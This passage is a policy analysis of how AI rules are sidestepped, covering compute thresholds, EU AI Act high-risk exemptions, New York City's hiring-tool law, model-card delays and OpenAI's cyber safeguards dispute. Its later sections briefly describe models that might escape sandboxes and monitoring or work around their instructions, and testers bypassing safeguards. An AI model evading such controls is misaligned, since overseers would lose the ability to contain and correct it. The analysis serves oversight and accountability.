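The requirement therefore falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln r years, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 2.1 years at r = 3 (2.30 / 1.10) and about 1.3 years at r = 6 (2.30 / 1.79).

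| Years from now | Operations needed at threefold improvement | At sixfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If a capability takes just enough training compute to reach California's threshold today, it would take less than that almost immediately, and less than the EU's threshold within about one to two years. To keep covering models with that capability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by at least two thirds every year.

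Both rates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Its 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. A tenfold fall would take 1.4 years at the fast end of that range and 3.9 years at the slow end. Later work by Epoch, based on scores across many benchmarks, suggests a rate nearer sixfold a year, also with wide uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale and that smaller models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, no single rate applies to every model, and the table may overstate how quickly small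 developers will reach a given capability.

DeepSeek's V3 allows a rough check. The usual estimate of training compute, in operations, is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on most of the common tests 21 months later with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved nearly threefold a year. This is one pair of models, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's figure. By these estimates, V3's compute was about a third of the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 exceeded.

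The largest training runs have grown at the same time, so a fixed threshold also covers more models. Epoch counted over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Some are no longer near the frontier, and their providers have the strongest case for rebutting the EU's presumption. A fixed threshold can therefore include outdated models while missing new ones that should be covered.

Training compute does not always rise from one leading model to the next. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had apparently found that spending money on reinforcement learning after the main training run improved the model more than spending it on a larger run would have. Epoch inferred this from indirect evidence, and it expected later models to use more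 compute again.

There is little reason to think OpenAI built GPT-5 to avoid a threshold. OpenAI released it before California's bill became law, and any plausible estimate of its training compute is above the EU's threshold. Developers would have commercial reasons to get more capability from each operation even without regulation, and those reasons account for most of the erosion that Epoch has measured.

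Deliberate avoidance is well documented for chips, where Nvidia's specifications show one product after another just below a published threshold. There is no comparable public case of a developer shortening or splitting a training run to stay under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. This is weak evidence that developers aren't doing so, because the leading ones have largely stopped publishing their training compute and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more. With errors that large, outside observers could hardly distinguish a group of models clustered at 9 × 10^24 operations from one spread evenly on both sides of 10^25.

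## "High-risk" uses in the EU AI Act and New York City's hiring law

The EU's compute threshold applies to general-purpose models. Another part of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems by their use, so a company that sells hiring or lending software can have heavy duties even if it used little computing to train its model. New York City has a narrower law that covers only hiring and promotion. Under both laws, the regulated company is the first to judge whether the rules apply to its system.

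### The EU list and its exceptions

The European Commission's *Article 6* classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. In the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

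The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records, design it for human oversight and check that it complies with the Act before selling it. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied these duties to every listed use. Lawmakers then added an exemption, Article 6(3). In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations asked them to remove it, arguing that it would let companies decide whether the rules applied to them.

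The exemption stayed. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". On the natural reading of the text, a provider meets this test if it intends the system to do any one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications
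- improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted letter
- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment on the list.

The last condition is probably the easiest to stretch, because almost anything that happens before a decision prepares for it. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act limits the condition to tasks whose possible effect on the later assessment is "very low". Its examples are file-handling functions such as indexing and searching.

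The exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people. In symbols, x is high-risk under the list if

L(x) and [F(x) or not (a(x) or b(x) or c(x) or d(x))]

L(x) is true if x has a listed use, F(x) if it performs profiling, and a to d if it meets the corresponding condition. Under the EU AI Act, meeting any one of the four conditions is enough for an exemption, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a holder to meet both of its conditions. Each condition in the Act therefore gives providers another way to avoid the high-risk classification, and only profiling rules out all four.

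The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Act probably treats profiling so strictly because such an evaluation is already a judgement about someone and will influence whoever reads it. The four conditions concern what the provider intends the system to do. The profiling rule is harder to avoid because it applies whenever the system "performs" profiling, whatever the provider intended.

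### One CV tool, described in two ways

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job and its recruiter has time to open 60. A vendor sells the employer a tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and lists the highest first. The EU AI Act lists this use, and the score evaluates each applicant's likely performance at work, so the tool is high-risk.

The vendor then removes the scores from the screen and describes the product as software that "prepares application files for the recruiter". That description could fit tools that do very different things.

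| What the tool does | Which 60 files the recruiter opens | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Shows scores, highest first | The 60 with the highest scores | High-risk |
| Hides the scores but keeps the files in the same order | The same 60 | High-risk |
| Keeps files in order of arrival and adds a summary of each applicant's strengths and weaknesses | The first 60 to arrive | Probably high-risk, because the summary evaluates the person |
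| Keeps files in order of arrival and copies dates, employers and qualifications into a standard form | The first 60 to arrive | Probably exempt |

The second version is the relabelled one. An inspector could test it by comparing the tool's order with a random one, which would give every applicant a 15 per cent chance of being among the 60. With the tool's order, the top 60 are nearly certain to be read and the other 340 have almost no chance, so the order materially influences the outcome even though a person makes every decision. The model also still evaluates people to produce the order, which is profiling whether or not anyone sees the scores.

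The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a provider that advertises "the best candidates first" would struggle to convince a regulator that its tool only handles files.

The Court of Justice of the EU has rejected a similar argument under data protection law. Schufa, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the lending decisions. In December 2023 the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on the score. The case did not concern the AI Act, but a court would probably treat a "preparatory" CV tool similarly.

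The third version is the hardest to classify because a summary written by a language model can easily contain both clerical copying, such as "2019 to 2021, sales assistant", and evaluation, such as "changes jobs often". The vendor may not know in advance which sentences the model will produce.

### The Commission's reading

The Commission had to publish guidelines on these questions, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission later extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a lawyers' briefing dated 12 November, still refers to a draft.

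The draft is strict on hiring. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that it treats analysing and filtering applications as a single high-risk process if the analysis may restrict someone's access to a job, so a vendor could not avoid the category by splitting the work into an "analysis" module and a separate filter. The Legal 500 summarises the main test as the system's actual influence on the decision, so a tool can still be high-risk even if a person formally decides. Both points suggest that the version of the CV tool with hidden scores would be high-risk.

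The guidelines will not be binding even when final, so a vendor could still argue for a broader reading of "preparatory". Secure Privacy expects that the vendor would need to document its reasons.

Regulators can also challenge a provider's classification. Under Article 80 of the Act, a national authority that has good reason to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it, and can order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid those requirements, the provider faces a fine. Proving that intent will be difficult, but the authority can order compliance without it. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

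### What exempted providers must register

A provider that exempts its own system must write down its assessment before selling it, show the assessment to national authorities if they ask, and enter the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, nearly removed the duty to enter the system in the database.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempted systems. It reasoned that these systems pose no significant risk and that registering them "would constitute a disproportionate compliance burden" (reproduced in *Modificacion del RIA*, Fernández Hernández, 2025). This reasoning depends on providers having classified their systems correctly, which the register helps others to check.

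Parliament and the member states kept the duty to register but required less information. A recital in the final text (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but in need of simplification. The amendments therefore deleted two items from the form. According to the old wording, as given by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these were a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk and a list of the member states where the provider had made it available.

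Seven items remain in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*: three contact details, the system's name, its intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on and whether the system is still on the market. In the CV example, a rejected applicant could find out that the vendor relies on the "preparatory task" condition, but not why the vendor thinks it applies. The applicant could still compare the registered purpose with the vendor's advertising, which would have been impossible under the Commission's proposal.

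Omitting the summary would save a provider little time, perhaps an hour, because it must write the full assessment anyway. The loss is probably modest too, because a regulator can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists, competitors and researchers can't.

### Later dates and older systems

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendments took effect, and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

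Missing standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first relevant standard only that October. National authorities were late too. A company trying to comply in August 2026 would have had little official guidance, so the delay looks more like a practical correction than an attempt to escape the rules. It still leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for another 16 months, although data protection and discrimination law apply throughout.

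The treatment of older systems is more open to avoidance. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Legal 500, the recitals apply this test by type and model, so a vendor that starts selling its CV tool in November 2027 can apparently keep selling the same version for years without the high-risk duties. This is the event route, with a significant change as the trigger. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but most employers are private.

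Commercial pressure limits the value of this. Vendors that don't improve their hiring software will lose customers, and a vendor that replaces the underlying model will have trouble calling the change minor. Smaller updates will be harder to judge, and vendors have a reason to present a large change as several small ones.

The classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many providers will exempt themselves. New York's law has been in force longer and gives some idea of what can happen.

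### New York's "substantially assist or replace"

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

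A tool is covered only if employers use its output, such as a score or recommendation, to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase in a rule of April 2023. An employer meets the definition if it does one of three things:

- relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
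- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human decisions.

This is much narrower than the test in the EU's draft guidelines. If an employer combines a tool's score with an interview and an assessment of experience, the law applies when the weights are 40, 30 and 30 per cent respectively. The second definition does not cover weights of 30, 35 and 35, or three equal weights.

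A lower weight doesn't necessarily mean less influence. With weights of 30, 35 and 35, take two applicants:

| | Tool's score | Interview | Experience | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 72.5 |
| Applicant B | 40 | 75 | 65 | 61.0 |

The human assessors preferred B in both of their assessments, but A gets the job because the tool scored A so much higher. B could argue that the tool's score had overruled the human assessments, which would meet the third definition, but the employer could reply that it had only added up three numbers.

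Most recruiters don't use explicit weights. A recruiter who sees a score next to each CV and decides by general impression may follow the score nearly every time, yet the employer can say in good faith that the score was one factor among many. Nobody outside the company can check this claim, and the employer does not have to record or report its conclusion that the law does not apply.

Employers that do commission an audit also have some choice over how to measure bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets them exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose the choice. The auditor decides what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Drawing on an auditing firm's experience, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the law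 requires only a minimum set of tests, and they list data reliability among the problems.

### The 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators took the position of job applicants and searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the documents required by Local Law 144. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

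These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool does not substantially assist or replace human discretion. It may also be covered and ignoring the law, or have posted an audit that the students could not find. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and the study's title is its name for this situation.

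The resulting uncertainty is very large. If all 18 employers with audits were covered by the law, and v of the other 373 were covered but published nothing, the rate of compliance is

18 / (18 + v)

The share of covered employers that complied could be anywhere from under 5% (if v is 373) to 100% (if v is 0). The study cannot narrow this range, and a larger sample would not help, because the missing information is how each employer uses its software.

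The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above it. The tools may have performed well, but an employer with a low ratio also has a strong reason to decide that its tool is outside the law. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could invite a lawsuit, while the fine for not publishing starts at $500 or less.

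### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and received two in the law's first two years. Operators at the city's 311 helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

Even a better helpline would probably have received few complaints. Applicants usually learn from the employer's required notice that software has scored their application, so when an employer gives no notice, they are less likely to know they have something to complain about.

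The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This is good evidence that the department had not looked very hard. It is weaker evidence that the employers broke the law, because the cases were only potential and some employers may not have been using a covered tool.

### The case for exempting minor tools

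Without exemptions, both laws would cover software that raises little concern. Local Law 144 expressly excludes junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets that do not materially affect people, although an employer could use any of them while hiring. The EU's draft guidelines, as quoted by the compliance vendor Modulos, describe the aim of the EU exemption as avoiding "unnecessary regulatory burdens for the majority of AI systems" in the listed areas.

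In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying with the high-risk rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or between 5 and 9 per cent of the price in total. If the costs were about the same for cheaper systems, they would exceed the price of a €5,000 program that finds duplicate applications, and a small vendor might stop selling it. Regulators would also have to find the dangerous systems among many more harmless ones.

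These are good reasons for exempting the duplicate-finder from the full set of duties, but not for letting a company exempt itself without telling anyone. In the EU, the vendor of an exempted tool will have to keep a written assessment and fill in a seven-item form, which takes far less work than full compliance and gives a regulator records to start from. A New York employer that decides the law does not cover its tool does not have to file anything.

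## Models called "experimental" or "not frontier"

AI developers, like New York employers, often decide for themselves whether a commitment covers them, but developers do so more publicly, each time they release a model. Their commitments generally apply only to "frontier" models, and some take effect only when a company "deploys" or releases one. Between March 2025 and February 2026, critics accused Google twice and OpenAI once of using these distinctions to delay or avoid publishing safety results.

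### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Anyone could use it for free, and Google claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". But the company did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety findings. According to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that this was because the company considered the model an "experimental" release, and that the card would follow at the production launch. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google also said it had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming".

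Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then Google was calling the model a "preview", although PauseAI describes it as essentially the same model. Google declared the model generally available on 17 June and issued a longer report that month.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the delay (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model. In the first case, the public was using a model whose dangers Google did not yet know, while in the second only the information was late. Google's statement supports the second explanation, but outsiders could not check it without the results.

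The wording Google had signed at Seoul in 2024, as held in AGORA, was loose enough to allow most of this.

| What Google promised at Seoul | What it did | Did it meet the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| To assess a model's risks before deploying it | Said it had tested the model before release | Yes, if its account is accurate |
| To report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Published a short card after 22 days and a longer report in June | Probably, because the text sets no deadline |
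| To be transparent about how it carries out its commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Gave few details of its tests for dangerous capabilities in the first card | Arguable |
| To explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders help assess risks | Did not answer reporters in April, mentioned unnamed outside testers from 28 April, and named the UK AI Security Institute in August | Only partly, and late |

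The Seoul text ties risk assessment to deployment but does not link publication to any event, so Google did not need the "experimental" label to comply. The label mattered more for Google's 2023 White House pledge to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn thought the pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because Google had released the model free to everybody, it could have disputed this only by claiming that the release was not public.

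Google had a reasonable case for waiting, because it kept changing the model between March and June and a model card written in March would soon have been out of date. But people were already using the March version, and Google could have published a provisional card and updated it. Limits on use may have reduced the hazard, but probably not by much, because anyone could sign up.

Waiting for a production launch can also mean that a company never publishes a model card. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which according to a footnote Google released "as an experimental model only".

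In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, publish evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that had tested each model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

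PauseAI's accusation was narrower than the letter's. PauseAI argued that the late card violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess models before deployment, but that Google's silence about government testers explicitly violated the promise to explain those testers' role. Google could answer that the second promise covers its general process and does not require it to list the testers for each model. The wording allows that reading, but the public would then be unable to tell whether anyone outside the company had tested a particular release.

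### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and did not publish a system card for it, saying it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI did not consider it frontier because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The public could not use either of those two models until 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1 was released.

The Seoul commitments cover only models that at least match the most advanced ones, so OpenAI's position fits the wording fairly well. Oddly, though, it means GPT-4.1 could go without a system card even though OpenAI had published one for GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

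In May Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller explanation. He said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations were different from those for a frontier model. A sensible argument supports this. If o3 is at least as good as GPT-4.1 at every dangerous task, and o3 is below a danger threshold, GPT-4.1 must be below it too. OpenAI did publish a system card for o3 and o4-mini, and found that neither reached its "High" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, so GPT-4.1 probably didn't either.

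But the argument holds only if o3 is better at every dangerous task, and leading on many benchmarks does not show that. The argument also covers only what a model can do. How readily GPT-4.1 refuses harmful requests depends on its own training, and a weaker model that refuses less often can be more dangerous in practice.

OpenAI published some of the missing results on 14 May, the day it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that the company's new Safety Evaluations Hub contained what OpenAI called a "subset" of its safety results, including some for GPT-4.1. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists the hub's topics as false statements, harmful content and resistance to attempts to get around the safeguards. These results address refusals but do not show how much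 the model could help someone plan a biological or cyber attack.

OpenAI later found an easier way to document small updates. When it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that described the safeguards as largely unchanged and gave new baseline safety results (OpenAI, 2025). A similar addendum for GPT-4.1 would have avoided most of the argument about whether that model was "frontier".

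### The Deep Think update

During the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told Fortune that it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston warned that later versions might then have no published results of their own. Something similar happened in February 2026 with Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons longer before answering.

Google had been more careful with earlier versions of Deep Think. In August 2025 it published a separate card for the Gemini 2.5 version, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). That November it gave the Gemini 3 version to safety testers before releasing it to subscribers, as announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. It published no new card for the "major upgrade" that, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, it released on 12 February 2026 to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan and to selected researchers,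 engineers and companies.

The upgraded Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, nearly double the 45.1 per cent that the November version had scored three months earlier. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 per cent without Deep Think, so a comparison with that figure exaggerates the improvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version then in force, required a further risk assessment if a new version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

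The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. Gallagher reports the replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

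A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on this model, which would mean that subscribers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The evidence supports her, although Google's first reply contradicts her. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion as Gallagher in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so a change of model would explain most of Deep Think's improvement.

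Google's reply might still be defensible under its own definitions. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and its current framework counts two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. By that definition, both sides could be describing the system accurately.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think. The model did not reach any of Google's critical capability levels, the thresholds at which Google expects a heightened risk of severe harm. It reached the early-warning threshold for cyber attacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but Deep Think did not make it more capable in that area. On a set of AI research tasks, it averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from 1.04.

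These results are fairly reassuring about the hazard, but Google did not say when it ran the tests. If it finished them before 12 February, it followed its framework and the public only had to wait a week for the results. If it finished them afterwards, subscribers were using the system before Google knew how it would score.

### How current rules define a release

California's Senate Bill 53, whose main duties began in January 2026, defines deployment almost as the British parliamentarians wanted. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Giving outsiders access does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate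 the model. A company might call a free public release an evaluation because it collects users' feedback, but that would be hard to defend when most people are using the model for ordinary work.

The law was already in force when Google upgraded Deep Think. Whether Google had to publish a report on 12 February depends partly on whether the model's training compute exceeded the law's threshold. Google has not disclosed that figure. It also depends on how much change counts as a substantial modification. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

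Under the EU AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The definitions in the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* depend on who receives the model. Neither text has a category for a "preview" or "experimental" release.

| Who can use the model | California's law | EU AI Act | Google's framework |
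|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, in a free "experimental" version | Deployed, unless development or evaluation is the primary purpose | On the market | External deployment |
| Paying subscribers, in a "preview" | Deployed | On the market | External deployment |
| A few outside testers | Not deployed, if testing is the primary purpose | Probably not on the market | Low-risk external deployment, for which Google may skip the full assessment |
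| Employees only | Not deployed, but some duties cover internal use | Usually not on the market | Internal deployment |

Under these definitions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as released on its first day. But Google's framework only determines when Google must assess a model. It sets no deadline for publishing the results.

The April revision also gave Google more discretion over updates like Deep Think. Previously, a material increase in performance was enough to require a new assessment. Now one is required only if Google also believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The framework also adds a smaller check of each new version's capabilities after training, which may include some automated tests for dangerous ones. These changes could sensibly avoid repeating expensive tests after harmless improvements, but a jump from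 45 to 85 per cent on a reasoning test would no longer require a full assessment by itself.

### Models that stay inside the company

A duty that begins at public release never applies to a model that only employees use. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and its staff use it to write code and run AI experiments. By June they have built a better model, and the company releases only that one. The January model may have had access to the company's most sensitive systems for five months without triggering the duty.

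Whether release is a sensible trigger for safeguards depends on the hazard. The public can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon, so it makes sense for safeguards against that misuse to start at release. But a thief could steal the weights before release, and a model that works around its instructions could do damage as soon as employees connect it to important systems.

Google treats these hazards differently in its framework. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions are enough to control its own staff. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research or undermine human control, it also requires safeguards for "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. Measures against theft apply whether or not Google releases the model.

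Google's framework is weakest in how the company would find out that an internal model needs these safeguards. The framework schedules the full capability assessment before the first external deployment. For a model that never leaves the company, Google would have to rely on the smaller checks after training and on signs that its own research was speeding up, unless it chose to do a full assessment. Google also decides for itself which internal uses are high-risk.

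California's law does more about internal use. Large developers must cover catastrophic risks from such use in their safety frameworks and send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders would generally learn of a problem only if the office or the company disclosed it.

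The EU position is less certain. According to a recital in the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that AI research fits this description. A regulator could reply that if an unreleased model writes the training data for a commercial one, that work is essential to the product.

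## OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's safety framework includes a duty that applies even when only the company's own staff use a model. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which seemed to trigger this duty. The company said at the time that it had intended the duty to have a further condition, which the model did not meet.

### What the framework requires

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at "Critical" creates a new kind of risk. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

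In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", whether by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. It must also have safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developers' intent.

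Cybersecurity is the only one of the three categories that carries this last duty. OpenAI controls its models partly by running them in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and monitoring what they do. A model that is good at hacking might get past both, and OpenAI would then have trouble managing every other risk.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. It had not specified them in 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

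An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### A precaution and a clarification

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. The model was the first to pass the cut-offs on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one test, a set of simulated networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The security firm Irregular ran a different test of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved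 none of it. OpenAI could have used that result to argue that the model was below the threshold, so the precaution counts in the company's favour.

OpenAI accepted the duty to guard against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically and required identity checks from people who often used the riskier functions. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute still found a general way around the safeguards in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected to catch people who got around them.

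To guard against misalignment, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this could not prevent harm well enough for the safeguards report its framework requires. In a system card note, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in future versions.

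The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but also that it had no "robust evaluations" for the ability and no settled cut-off. It had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well an AI agent completes tasks by typing commands to a computer.

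### From "if A" to "if A and B"

Let A mean that a model is High in cybersecurity, B that it has long-range autonomy, and D that OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. On the critics' reading of the framework, OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards if

A and D

On OpenAI's reading, it needs them only if

A and B and D

This is the condition route. The number of models the extra condition exempts depends on what OpenAI does when it can't measure B reliably. OpenAI used a different standard of proof for each capability, treating an inability to rule out A as enough to trigger safeguards and a lack of evidence for B as enough to avoid them.

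| Reading | When OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The critics' | The model may be High in cybersecurity | Needed |
| OpenAI's, as it applied it | The model may be High and has shown long-range autonomy | Not needed |
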